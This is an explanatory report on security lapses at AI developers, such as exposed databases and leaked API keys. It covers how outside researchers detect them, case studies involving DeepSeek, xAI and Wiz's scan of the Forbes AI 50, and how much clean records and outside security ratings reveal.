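# Security maturity and operational failures at AI developers: how they are detected and assessed

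## What security lapses at AI developers are and what it means to assess them

A security lapse is a failure in an organisation's own security practice, such as leaving a folder of customer files open to anyone on the internet, publishing code that contains a password, or putting a test system online without checking it. It is a lapse even if nobody exploits it. AI developers, the organisations that train or release advanced AI models, have the same kinds of lapses as other technology companies, but what those lapses expose can be more valuable. Outsiders struggle to tell whether a developer with no publicly known security problems has good security practices or has just been lucky.

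*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent checks on AI companies, uses "assessment" broadly for any activity that verifies a specific claim (such as that a company encrypts its backups), evaluates some property of a system or organisation (such as how quickly staff cancel a leaked password), or does both. An audit is a systematic assessment in which a qualified party examines records, technology and conduct to see whether claims are accurate or the company meets a standard.

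### What there is to protect

The most valuable single item is the file of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids that expense and escapes the developer's monitoring and usage rules. To run the stolen model, the thief needs only computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights. Foreign intelligence services, rival developers and criminals all have reason to want the file. The defender's one natural advantage is the file's size, because the weights of a leading model fill terabytes and a transfer that large is easier to notice.

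Training methods can be much smaller. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), points out that a valuable technique may fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation, and that it is also stored in documents, chat channels and people's memories. A stolen method can improve every later model the thief builds, but using it takes computing power, data and engineers. The likely thieves are therefore rival developers and states with AI programmes.

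User data means prompts, conversations and uploaded files. Criminals want it because private details make fraudulent messages convincing. A leak at 302.ai, which resells access to other firms' chatbots and is not itself an AI developer, shows what this data can include. Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* reports that the leak exposed 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs, some with birth dates and home addresses.

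A credential is a password, key or token that grants access to a system, and its value depends on what it gives access to. Thieves use stolen credentials quickly. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that researchers at the security firm Dragos planted fake cloud keys in prompts they sent to AI providers. In the most serious case, someone stole a couple of hundred of the keys, tried some within hours and went on to make tens of thousands of requests.

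Unreleased plans, such as launch dates and draft announcements, interest competitors, investors and journalists. If they leak, the harm is usually commercial rather than public. Test environments, where staff try things out before release, are useful to an attacker mainly as a way into other systems, though at an AI developer they may also hold an unreleased model.

### Three families of lapse

**Misconfigured cloud and web services.** Developers keep much of their data on rented computers in the cloud. A storage bucket holds files there, like a shared folder with its own web address, and its settings determine whether only named colleagues or anyone on the internet can open it. Authentication is how a system checks that visitors are who they claim to be, usually by asking for a password or key. Suppose an AI company keeps customers' conversations in a bucket, and an engineer makes it public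 so that a contractor can fetch one file, then forgets to change it back. This is an exposure, which means that outsiders can reach data or a system that its owner meant to keep private.

The software in that example worked as designed. A misconfiguration is a setting that makes a system less secure than its owner intended, as opposed to a flaw in the software itself. The glossary of NIST, the American standards agency, includes differing definitions under *misconfiguration*. One treats bad settings as a kind of vulnerability, while another reserves "vulnerability" for software flaws. The distinction matters in practice because a software maker can fix a flaw for all its customers with one update, but a wrong setting stays wrong until someone at the affected company notices it.

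One kind of security lapse is an exposed credential, such as an API key. An API (application programming interface) lets one program send requests to another, and an API key is a long string of characters sent with each request to identify the account behind it. Most such keys work for anyone who has them. A researcher might type a key into a script to save time and then publish the script on a code-sharing site. Even if she deletes the line the next morning, the site keeps earlier versions of the file, and anyone who finds the key there can use it until someone cancels it.

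**Weak deployment review.** Deployment review is the set of checks that a change, product, model or test environment must pass before it goes live. For example, a company might build a test environment, meant to be sealed off from the internet, where an AI agent (a model that can take actions on a computer) practises breaking into dummy websites. The company's checklist covers products for customers but not internal tests, so nobody tests the seal. If the seal fails, the agent's requests reach other people's real websites. This is a fault in the company's procedure, and NIST counts weak procedures and internal controls as vulnerabilities, along with bugs in code.

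One incident can involve all three. Chainstack, a blockchain infrastructure company, put a monitoring dashboard online in a test system with the default administrator password and no other protection. An attacker logged in, obtained machine credentials that also worked on the live systems, and reached customers' names, emails and scrambled passwords, according to The Block's *Chainstack says AI-powered security breach exposed customer data; threat now contained* (2026).

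Some weaknesses stay hidden because a control fails open, meaning that it falls back to a less secure state when something goes wrong. An electronic door that unlocks in a power cut fails open. So does a login page that checks passwords with a second computer and lets the visitor in if it gets no reply. A tester who tries that page when both computers are working will see it reject wrong passwords. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, attributes the design to a wish to keep systems running and reduce support costs, and warns that it gives administrators a false sense of security. A permissive default can have a similar effect without any error. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, reported that Anthropic's website system, which exposed drafts about an unreleased model in March 2026, treated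 each upload as public unless someone marked it private.

Attackers need few resources to exploit these lapses. Experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated misconfigurations and exposed credentials as feasible routes to training secrets even for the weakest class of attacker, roughly one person with limited expertise, several days and $1,000. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute this mainly to defenders' human and process failures. The ratings are the judgement of about 20 specialists, not a count of real thefts, but the Chainstack case, which began with a default password, is broadly consistent with them.

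### Four questions that people run together

Asking whether a developer is "secure" involves at least four questions, and a company can do well on one and badly on another.

A single observation can settle whether a developer has a security lapse now. A stranger who opens a cloud storage bucket that should be private has found one, though that finding may be out of date by the evening. Brundage and colleagues warn that even the conclusions of a full audit can become misleading within days or weeks because AI systems change so often.

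The usual measure of how soon a lapse is noticed is dwell time, the time between the start of an exposure or intrusion and its discovery. Chainstack's attacker got in on 26 October 2026 and the company detected the intrusion on 31 October, a dwell time of five days. But the dashboard was already open before the attacker found it, and The Block did not report for how long, so five days is only a minimum for the exposure. At 302.ai, Cybernews found an open bucket in early August 2026 and saw it closed about a month later. How long it had been open before August, and whether anyone else had found it, remained unknown in TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files*. That month measures the time to repair after an outsider's discovery and may not reflect the company's own ability to notice the exposure.

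An organisation's security maturity is how complete, consistent and institutionalised its security practices are, and therefore how reliably they prevent lapses. Complete practices cover forgotten test servers as well as the main product. Consistent practices are followed even in the week before a launch, and institutionalised practices continue after the person who introduced them leaves. A maturity model divides maturity into stages. The US Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity Capability Maturity Model (C2M2)* compares these stages to crawling, walking and running.

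RAND's five security levels are defined by the strongest attacker that the whole system could stop, from amateurs up to the most capable states. Assessments must cover the whole system because attackers choose their route. RAND listed 38 ways to get at model weights, from exposed credentials to bribery and armed break-ins, and strength against one category gives no protection from the others. A developer can therefore follow good security practice and still be unable to stop a strong attacker. RAND names American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft among organisations that had invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches.

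| Question | Evidence that bears on it directly | Evidence that bears on it weakly |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a lapse now? | Scans from outside; hands-on tests; a staff member's report of a current problem | Maturity ratings and audits from months ago |
| How soon would anyone notice? | Incident reports with dates; planted credentials that raise an alarm when someone uses them | Scans, which can find a lapse without revealing whether its owner knows |
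| How reliable are the practices? | Audits with inside access; maturity ratings that someone has checked; causes that recur across incident reports; staff accounts | Scores computed from outside; a company's description of its own policies |
| Which attacker would the whole system stop? | Attack exercises by skilled testers; audits of the whole organisation, including staff and suppliers | A clean outside scan; a test of one product |

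Many assessments are bad because they use evidence for one of these questions to answer another. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the general mistake of examining one component and drawing a conclusion about the whole organisation.

### What one lapse proves, and what a clean record proves

A hypothetical careful company that makes 10,000 changes to its systems in a year and gets one in 10,000 wrong is about as likely to have a lapse as a careless company that makes 100 changes and gets one in 100 wrong. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one lapse in the year is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the error rate and n is the number of changes. That is about 63 percent for both companies. Learning that one of them had a lapse therefore gives no reason to think it is the careless one, even though the careless company's error rate is a hundred times higher.

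The US National Security Agency and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) compiled an advisory on common misconfigurations from their own teams' assessments of large organisations. The security vendor WatchGuard, summarising the advisory in *Top 10 Misconfigurations according to CISA*, reports that even organisations with mature security have these problems.

The details of a lapse are more informative than the fact that it happened. Lapses often share a cause, as when one faulty template exposes fifty storage buckets. A second lapse with the same cause as the first suggests that the company fixed the first one without changing the practice that led to it. It also matters who found the problem, how long it lasted, and whether the company knew it had the exposed system.

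By the same arithmetic, both invented companies have a 37 percent chance of a year without a lapse, so a clean record does not distinguish them either, even if every lapse becomes public. If the public learns of only one lapse in ten, the careless company has about a 90 percent chance of a year with no publicly known lapse. The share of lapses that stays hidden may be large where the attackers are strong. According to RAND's 2024 report, most advanced intruders go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

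A lack of reported incidents does not show that a developer is secure. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) argues that a break-in shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure. A successful attack can therefore disprove the claim that a set of precautions is sufficient, but no observation can disprove the claim that a particular precaution is *necessary*, because a critic would have to show that a system without it is secure. A list of required practices can thus grow for years without any observation showing that an item is unnecessary, and a high score against the list is not yet evidence that the practices work.

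Assessors can still learn something from a record with no known lapses. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes that security claims should develop through counterexamples, much as the philosopher Karl Popper thought scientific theories do. People state a claim, others try to disprove it, and the claim changes when they succeed. If that is right, how much a clean record shows depends on how thoroughly people searched for lapses. Six months without a known exposure is very weak evidence if nobody looked, but much stronger if capable testers spent those months looking and the company kept logs that would have shown unauthorized access.

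## External reconnaissance: exposed services and leaked credentials

External reconnaissance means studying an organisation's systems using only what is visible from the public internet. Researchers and attackers can both start without permission or an inside source, so what one can find, the other usually can too. How much the method reveals about any one developer's practices depends on how many developers the researcher examined and how thoroughly.

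### How a researcher finds an exposure

External reconnaissance begins with a list of the organisation's websites, servers, databases and storage. Certificate transparency logs are a good place to start. A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate, a signed file that an approved issuer grants to whoever controls the site's name. To help expose certificates granted by mistake or to a fraudster, the main browsers reject most certificates that do not appear in public logs. As a side effect, anyone can read the logs and learn the names of machines that a company never advertised. If an engineer gets a certificate for a test server with "staging" in its name, that name becomes public. The logs omit machines that have no certificate, and a wildcard certificate, which covers every name under a domain, does not list those names.

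A researcher can also find more of a company's machines through the domain name system, which translates names into the numerical addresses that computers use. They can look up likely names such as "dev" or "admin" under the company's domain to see which ones exist, or search archives of earlier lookups without contacting the company's systems. Internet-wide scans start from addresses instead of names. The older and still common kind of internet address allows only about 4.3 billion combinations, few enough for a program to try them all. Search engines such as Shodan let users search the results, for example for every machine that seems to run a particular database program, whoever owns it.

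Next the researcher works out what each machine is running. A server listens for different kinds of traffic on numbered ports. Websites normally use ports 80 and 443, and other programs have their own usual ports. The reply from a port often reveals which software is using it and whether it requires a password. Some replies come from honeypots, decoy servers that imitate vulnerable software so that security teams can record who attacks them.

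Attributing an exposed machine or leaked key to its owner can be harder than finding it. A database under a company's own domain name is easy to attribute, but an unnamed server at a rented cloud address might belong to the company, a contractor, a customer or a student. *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (Truffle Security, 2026) used registered contact details and username patterns to sort 9,308 leaked, working keys to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and linked 817 of them to businesses.

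Researchers try to confirm an exposure in the least intrusive way. Listing the names of a database's tables shows that the database is open without copying its contents. With a leaked key, a researcher can query the service to find out which account the key belongs to. Truffle Security limited itself to such requests, reading account details such as permission names and the previous month's spending, but no stored data.

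Under responsible disclosure, a researcher who finds a lapse reports it privately to the owner and allows time for repair before publishing. Rating companies collect similar observations automatically, on a much larger scale, and turn them into numerical scores.

### Where the researcher has to stop

Reading a public log raises little legal difficulty, but entering somebody else's system raises more. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 both make unauthorised access to a computer an offence, and good intentions alone do not make access authorised. A database with no password is an awkward case because anyone can open it, even though the owner never meant to allow that. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges over good-faith security research, but that policy does not bind private litigants or other countries.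 A company can remove much of the doubt by publishing a policy that permits certain kinds of testing and gives an address for reports.

Ethical limits are stricter than legal ones in some places and less clear in others. Most researchers would agree that they should not change anything, copy data in bulk or use a stolen key to reach another system. There is less agreement on how much they may read. The security company Intruder found thousands of openly reachable AI models and sent each a one-word greeting, but stopped there because it thought going further would be wrong. Cybernews read enough of the chat logs at 302.ai, a chatbot reseller, to recognise one corporate customer's support conversations. This showed how sensitive the data was, but it also intruded somewhat on the privacy of the people in those conversations.

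### DeepSeek's open database

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, became widely known in January 2025, when its R1 model rivalled leading American systems. Wiz, a cloud security company, examined it from outside and mapped around 30 subdomains, the named divisions of a company's main domain. Most held expected content such as the chatbot, a status page and documentation. Wiz then checked beyond the usual web ports and found two others open, 8123 and 9000, on hosts including one named "dev".

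ClickHouse, a program for storing and searching very large collections of records, was running behind those ports with no password. It has a web page where visitors can run database queries in SQL, and Wiz used it to list the tables. One table held more than a million log entries dating from 6 January 2025, including users' chats in plain text, API keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. Wiz had full control of the database, so an attacker could probably have altered the records as well as read them. Depending on the server's settings, an attacker might also have extracted passwords and other files from the machine. Wiz did not try this and wrote that it ran no intrusive queries beyond enumeration (listing what is there), though its description of the logs suggests that its researchers saw at least some of the entries.

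The researchers had no known contact at DeepSeek, so they sent their findings to every email address and LinkedIn profile they could find, according to Engadget's *Security researchers found a big hole in DeepSeek's security* (2025). Engadget reported that DeepSeek locked the database within 30 minutes. Wiz's chief technology officer, Ami Luttwak, said it took "less than an hour" in an interview reported by Satter in *Sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to web, Israeli cyber firm says*, while CyberScoop reported that it took hours.

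The database had been open for an unknown length of time. The earliest log entry does not show when the exposure began, because DeepSeek could have opened the port after that entry or deleted older records. The Deccan Herald reported that Luttwak thought the database was so easy to find that others had probably found it too, but Engadget noted that there was no evidence of this. Only DeepSeek's access records, if it kept them, could show who else had accessed the database.

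How easily Wiz found the database is more telling than the exposure itself. Nir Ohfeld, Wiz's head of vulnerability research, said that exposures like this usually turn up in a neglected service after hours of scanning. Wiz found this one in minutes. DeepSeek would very likely have found the same open ports with a routine external scan of its own domains, so it probably either ran no such scan or did not act on the result.

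### Keys in public code

Finding leaked credentials requires a different search, through the code that programmers share on GitHub in folders called repositories. Programmers can include keys in that code by accident, and *Leaking Secrets in the Age of AI*, an earlier Wiz study, explains some of the ways this happens. Notebooks, which researchers use to keep code and its results together, were the worst file type. A programmer can load a key correctly from a private file, then print the settings to check them, and the notebook saves the key with the rest of the output. Other keys leaked from configuration files that connect AI tools to outside services, because the setup instructions for those tools told users to paste the key directly into the file.

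GitHub scans public code for keys, but Wiz's *Leaking Secrets in the Age of AI* found that this protection depends on whether the company that issued the key has joined the scheme. Most companies that have joined do not cancel leaked keys automatically, because they fear interrupting their customers' work.

In November 2025 Wiz ran a more thorough search on the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI companies. Wiz's *Exposure Report* divides the search into depth, perimeter and coverage. For depth, Wiz looked beyond the current version of a company's code to the full history of changes, forks (copies of repositories under other accounts), deleted forks, the logs of automated tasks, and gists, which are short snippets that users post separately.

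Perimeter meant extending the search to people around the company. Wiz started with the public members of each company's GitHub organisation and added likely employees: followers of the organisation, people whose profiles mentioned it, contributors to its code, and people Wiz could match to related accounts on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, or npm, a library of software packages. It then checked the candidates manually and automatically. The earlier study suggests why this was worthwhile, since 56 percent of the secrets it found that could affect a company were in employees' personal repositories.

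Coverage meant recognising types of key that other scanners often miss, including those for Weights & Biases, a service that records training experiments, and for Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI.

Wiz found verified leaks at 65 percent of the Forbes AI 50 companies that had a GitHub presence. It counted a leak as verified only after checking that the secret was real, which excludes dummy keys and old examples. Wiz left out "the few without a GitHub presence" but did not publish how many there were. SecurityWeek's *Many Forbes AI 50 Companies Leak Secrets on GitHub* correctly limits the figure to firms with a GitHub footprint, but Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Leading AI Companies Found With Verified Secrets Leaks* and Wiz's own introduction apply it to all 50. The figure cannot be exact for all 50, because 65 percent of 50 is 32.5. If four companies had no GitHub presence, for instance,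 30 leaking firms would be 65 percent of the remaining 46 but 60 percent of the full list.

The list also doesn't exactly match the set of AI developers, because it includes Crusoe, which supplies computing power, and leaves out publicly traded companies such as Google and Meta.

The 65 percent figure counts all the leaks equally, though some were much more serious than others. At one company, which Wiz did not have permission to name, a Hugging Face token in a deleted fork gave access to about 1,000 private models, and employees' keys exposed the training data for many more. At LangChain, which makes tools for building AI applications, leaked keys allowed someone to manage the company's account on its own monitoring service and list its members. The voice-generation company ElevenLabs had left a key in a configuration file.

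One company had no public repositories and only 14 members in its GitHub organisation, but still leaked secrets. Scanning its own public code could not have caught the leak, so it would have had to check places such as employees' personal accounts. Another company had 60 public repositories and 28 members, and Wiz found no exposed secrets. Wiz had hypothesised that any AI company with a big enough GitHub footprint "DEFINITELY has exposed secrets", and it took this exception as a sign that the company managed its secrets well. That may be right, but the scan may also have missed a leak.

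### What a clean scan is worth

If a scan catches 80 percent of the companies that have a leak, and every company it flags does have one, then the share of all companies with a leak is the flagged share divided by the catch rate, which is 0.65 / 0.80, or about 81 percent. The 80 percent is an invented figure, since Wiz has not published a catch rate.

So about 16 in every 100 companies leak without the scan noticing, and they sit among the 35 in 100 with a clean result. A company with a clean result would still have a 46 percent chance of a leak. The scan has taught the assessor something, since the chance was 81 percent beforehand, but a clean result is far from an all-clear. The answer is sensitive to the assumption:

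| Assumed catch rate | Share of companies that really leak | Chance that a company with a clean scan leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 65% | 0% |
| 90% | 72% | 21% |
| 80% | 81% | 46% |
| 70% | 93% | 80% |

Wrong attributions lower the estimate. A genuine key can belong to an employee's hobby project, for example. If the scan wrongly flagged 5 percent of the companies that had no leak, the share leaking would be (0.65 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 80 percent, so a few errors would hardly change the result. The catch rate matters much more, and it probably differs between companies. Wiz may well identify a larger share of a company's staff when employees name their employer on GitHub.

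The share of organisations found to have exposed secrets can vary considerably with how thoroughly researchers search. Wiz's earlier study found exposed secrets in around 20 percent of the organisations it checked, compared with 65 percent in the later study. The increase is not evidence that AI companies became more careless, because the two studies covered different organisations and searched them differently. Wiz also called its earlier work unsystematic and did not fully disclose how it had chosen its targets.

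### Keys that keep working

A leaked key is dangerous for as long as it works. Thieves do use such keys, including one stolen from the AI evaluator METR. Two leaks at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, show how long a key can keep working after someone has noticed the leak.

In the first case, a member of xAI's technical staff published a key in a GitHub repository. KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a security news site, reported that the key gave access to at least 60 private or specially adapted models. Some were unreleased versions of Grok, xAI's chatbot, and others appeared to have been trained further on data from SpaceX and Tesla. GitGuardian, which scans public code for secrets, had automatically alerted the employee on 2 March 2025. The key still worked on 30 April. GitGuardian then wrote to xAI's security team, which told it to report the matter through xAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders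 for finding flaws. The repository disappeared a few hours later.

The 59 days suggest that xAI was not searching effectively for its own keys in its employees' public code. GitGuardian found this one with an automated scan, and the company that issues a key is well placed to recognise it. The delay does not prove that xAI's security team knew about the leak and did nothing, because the alert went to the person who made the mistake and may not have reached anyone else.

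The second leak came in July 2025. Marko Elez, who worked for the US government's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), published a script containing an xAI key that gave access to at least 52 models, including one created four days earlier. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), the repository was taken down soon after Philippe Caturegli of the security consultancy Seralys emailed Elez, but the key still worked when the story was published.

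Caturegli took the repetition as a sign of negligence and a broken security culture. That inference is reasonable about how xAI manages keys, since both keys still worked after someone had warned about them. It is weaker about xAI's staff, because Elez worked elsewhere when he published his key. The July story confuses the issue by describing the person who leaked the first key as another DOGE employee, whereas the May story identified that person as a member of xAI's staff.

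Truffle Security's study shows how common this failure is outside AI. Between August 2022 and August 2026, its scanners found 64,024 different AWS keys in public places, all working when found. On 10 August 2026 the firm rechecked the 10,616 for which it had complete credentials, and 88 percent still worked. Among the keys linked to businesses, 768 gave full control of the company's AWS account. Where Amazon disclosed the creation date, the median working key was five years old. In 86 percent of the cases the firm could check, the user had no newer key.

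The sample behind the 88 percent figure leaves out the most careful owners, because it excludes keys cancelled within minutes, before Truffle Security's scanners reached them. It also mixes keys found in 2022 with keys found recently, so the figure is not a survival rate over any fixed period. Most of the accounts mattered little. Among those whose spending was readable, median spending in July was three cents, which suggests an abandoned experiment.

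Detection alone did not fix the problem. Amazon had itself found and restricted 929 of the working keys. Of those, 112 carried a version of the restriction that Amazon stopped applying in 2023, so their owners had left the problem unresolved for about three years. The cloud economist Corey Quinn, whose analysis appears in The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work*, reads Amazon's published policy as still allowing a thief with a restricted key to run commands on existing machines and switch off the account's activity log. His conclusion is based on the policy's wording rather than a demonstrated attack.

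The largest single source of keys was Hugging Face, where 3,394 public datasets contained 8,482 working keys. Most of those datasets were snapshots of public code repackaged for training models. A programmer who deletes a key from GitHub cannot delete it from every copy of such a dataset.

Credential leaks also happen outside young technology companies. KrebsOnSecurity's *CISA Admin Leaked AWS GovCloud Keys on Github* (2026) describes a public repository in which a CISA contractor exposed credentials to highly privileged government cloud accounts. CISA is the American cybersecurity agency that advises others on misconfigurations.

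### Surveys of AI software that anyone can run

Several large scans with "AI" in their headlines count installations of AI software, much of it free to download. The people running this software include banks, marketing agencies and hobbyists, so a high rate of exposure is evidence about users of AI tools and the tools' default settings, not about how AI developers protect their models.

In an article contributed to The Hacker News in May 2026, the company Intruder described a scan that used certificate transparency logs to identify just over 2 million hosts with 1 million exposed services. Many ran software that does not require a password by default. Intruder sent the word "Hello" to more than 5,200 servers running Ollama, a program for running AI models locally, and 31 percent responded without requiring authentication. It also found more than 90 exposed installations of platforms for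 building AI agents, in sectors including government and finance, where a stranger could have changed the agents' instructions.

Wiz surveyed installations of LiteLLM, a free program that companies place between their own applications and the AI providers they pay. Anyone who has its administrator key can control the program and read the provider keys stored in it. The setup guide uses "sk-1234" as an example key and tells operators to replace it. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin* (2026) reports that Wiz found 3,074 installations through Shodan in February 2026, and that 294 of them (9.6 percent) accepted the example key. Of those, 191 had no key set and would have accepted anything, and the other 103 still used the example.

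To get these numbers, Wiz had to try a password on servers it did not own. This is more intrusive than reading a reply from an open port, even when the password is printed in a public manual.

A second scan in August found more than 85,000 installations, almost thirty times the February count. Wiz thought that most were honeypots or test systems and that the two counts could not be compared. The February sample may also have included honeypots, so the 9.6 percent figure may not be exact for real companies.

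Attribution is harder still when an AI company's customers make the mistakes. Researchers at the German security firm Crissy Field examined 159,041 projects made with Lovable, a service that builds web applications from plain-language descriptions. Of the 34,545 that used the database service Supabase, 24,664 (71 percent) returned records to anyone who asked, according to Cybernews' *Apps built on Lovable AI expose passport details and 200,000 chat messages*. Some of those records may have been public on purpose, as a shop's price list would be. The 7,403 sites with readable email addresses are more worrying. Nobody had broken into Lovable. The customers, or the software acting for them, had failed to set access rules, and Lovable described the matter as a wider problem with Supabase databases. An assessor could reasonably hold a company responsible for defaults that so many of its customers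 get wrong, but that would be a judgement about its product rather than the security of its own systems.

Some organizations that expose machine-learning tools are also AI developers. Charan Akiri, a security engineer at Reddit, found thousands of exposed tools, and 404 Media's *Thousands of Internal AI Training Datasets, Tools Exposed to Anyone* reported that some belonged to large technology companies. These tools can hold training datasets and models. Anyone using such a survey as evidence about AI developers would first have to identify the installations that developers own.

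### What the scanners sell

Almost all of this research comes from companies that sell protection against the problem they describe. Wiz's first study of leaked keys includes a note about the company's own secret scanner. Truffle Security published its AWS figures to coincide with the launch of a product that analyses leaked AWS keys. Intruder ends its article by recommending itself. It also claims that AI infrastructure was more exposed than any other software it had investigated, but gives no figures for the other software.

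Commercial interest does not make the individual findings false. DeepSeek closed its database after Wiz reported it, and the owner of a leaked key can check whether it works. Commercial interest has more influence over which companies the researchers examine, what they count and how they describe the total. Wiz's first study also shows a small sign of haste, as its summary says that four of the five most common kinds of secret were related to AI, while the body says three.

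Selective publication is harder to correct for. Wiz examined DeepSeek because it was in the news, and researchers rarely publish scans that find nothing. If they examined 20 developers and wrote only about the one with an open database, readers would not know that the other 19 had been examined. The Forbes AI 50 study is less affected by this problem, because Wiz used Forbes's list of companies and reported that it found nothing at some of them.

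The companies Wiz named publicly are a skewed selection. It named LangChain and ElevenLabs, which both fixed their leaks promptly, but not the company with 1,000 exposed models, which had not given permission. Someone who searched for past leaks before choosing a supplier would find the two companies that cooperated and miss the one with the more serious problem.

### How a company answers a warning

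Outsiders can rarely observe a company's security practices directly, but a researcher who reports a lapse sees a little of them, starting with whether the report gets through. Wiz knew of no contact at DeepSeek. In the Forbes study, almost half of Wiz's disclosures failed to reach the company or got no answer, and many companies had no official channel for them. In Wiz's earlier study, the overwhelming majority of its first messages warning small startups went unanswered.

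The "almost half" figure combines companies that never published a contact address, which takes almost no effort, with companies that ignored a clear warning, which is worse. An unanswered LinkedIn message could reflect either failing, because a message from a stranger about a leaked password looks much like a fraud.

Assessors can then check whether the company's fix ended the exposure. Closing DeepSeek's database to the public did, but the xAI key kept working after the script containing it was removed from GitHub. TechRadar reported that 302.ai eventually closed its storage without replying to the researchers. The closure came a month after the discovery, but neither Cybernews nor TechRadar reports when the researchers warned the company, so it may have responded in less time than that.

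There is little to compare these cases with. A summary of The Register's *Security boffins harvest bumper crop of API keys from web* describes a search of 10 million websites that found 1,748 working credentials, which had been public for 12 months on average. Within two weeks of the researchers notifying the owners, that number had fallen by half. By that standard, LangChain and ElevenLabs probably did well, and xAI was not unusually slow to disable the July key, which still worked a day after its publication. xAI was unusually slow with the earlier key, which still worked almost two months after the first warning.

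Still, a fast response is an imperfect sign of maturity. DeepSeek had the world's attention that week and a lot to lose, and a company can close one port in half an hour without having a reliable way to find the next one. A slow response from a ten-person startup may mean only that nobody there works on security full time, though that is worth knowing if the startup holds other people's data. A company that cancels a leaked key, checks its records to see whether anyone else had used it, and searches for the same mistake elsewhere has done much more than one that just deletes the file. However, an outside researcher can usually confirm only that the key has stopped working.

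## Security scores computed from outside and whether they predict breaches

Security rating companies scan hundreds of thousands of organisations from outside and reduce each one's results to a single score, much as credit bureaus do for borrowers. Insurers use the scores to price policies, and large companies use them to vet suppliers. The scores depend on the assumption that visible faults, such as an expired certificate on a web server, tend to go with faults that outsiders can't see. Studies of ordinary organisations partly support this. Organisations with low scores report more breaches, but most of them have no known breach in a given year.

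### How observations become a grade

A rater starts by collecting signs of good or bad upkeep. A server's reply often includes the version of its software, which the rater can check against lists of known flaws. A company's public domain records show whether it uses DMARC, a setting that asks other mail servers to reject forged messages in its name. Anyone who connects to a website can see its certificate and its encryption settings (TLS, formerly SSL). Infected computers often send spam or probe other networks, and security groups publish blacklists of the addresses they see doing this. Collections of stolen data show which companies' staff passwords have leaked.

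The rater then has to assign each address to an organisation. Company Watch's *cyber risk* describes how the firm regularly scans the whole range of IPv4 addresses and maps them to domain names and then to companies. Rankiteo, another rater, also counts a subsidiary's weaknesses against its parent. A mistake at this stage can lower a company's score because of a machine that somebody else runs.

The rater then combines the individual scores into a weighted average. Suppose a company gets 90 for encryption and 40 for keeping its software up to date. It scores 65 if the two count equally, but 52.5 if updates count three times as much. Raters choose different weights because they differ on what matters. In a sample score from Rankiteo, DMARC alone carries about 17 percent of the weight.

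Commercial raters often keep their formulas secret. Rated companies want to know which repairs would raise their scores, so *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings* (2026) proposes a machine-learning model that estimates this without revealing the formula. The model's estimates were less reliable for low-scoring companies, which have the most to repair. A company that follows the estimates may also fix what the rater can see and neglect the rest.

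Finally, the rater compares the organisation with its peers, for example a university with other universities. Some products estimate risk from the peer group alone. Moody's, in *Fortifying Risk Management with Advanced Cybersecurity Analytics*, describes sorting over 300 million organisations into more than 600,000 groups, which allows it to assign a risk level to a company that nobody has rated. Because that level is based on the type of company, it gives no evidence about how well this particular company looks after its systems.

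### Forecasting breaches from 258 measurements

The best-known academic test is *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (Liu, Sarabi and colleagues, 2015). Most of the researchers worked at the University of Michigan, and the US National Science Foundation and Department of Homeland Security partly funded the work. Two of the seven researchers also belonged to the company QuadMetrics, and the paper promotes its method for choosing suppliers and pricing insurance.

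The researchers described each organisation with 258 numbers. Five measured mismanagement, such as the share of its website certificates that browsers would not trust and the share of its mail servers that would forward anyone's messages. Another 180 were daily counts, over 60 days, of its internet addresses on blacklists for spam, phishing and scanning. A further 72 were statistics calculated from those counts, including how long periods of heavy blacklisting lasted and how often they returned. The last was the organisation's total number of internet addresses, a measure of its size.

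They used more than 1,000 publicly reported incidents from August 2013 to December 2014 as outcomes. They trained a random forest, a program that builds many decision trees from random parts of the data and combines their outputs into a probability. They trained it on roughly the earlier half of the incidents, then tested how well it could distinguish the victims in the later half from a large random sample of other organisations. This was a fair test of forecasting because they never trained the program on incidents later than those it had to predict.

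The program flags an organisation when the probability it assigns passes a threshold, which the researchers could adjust. At one setting it flagged 90 percent of the victims (the true positive rate) and 10 percent of the other organisations (the false positive rate). With all three incident collections combined, it could also flag 88 percent of the victims and 4 percent of the others. The paper's headline figure of 90 percent overall accuracy is much less informative. Victims made up far less than 1 percent of all organisations, so a program that labelled every organisation safe would be more than 99 percent accurate.

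Used alone, the statistics about bad spells predicted breaches best and the mismanagement measures worst, though the mismanagement measures added a lot to the others. Liu and colleagues suggest that an organisation's people and processes change slowly, so how quickly it cleans up infected machines reflects something lasting about it. If so, an assessor learns more from months of observation than from a single scan.

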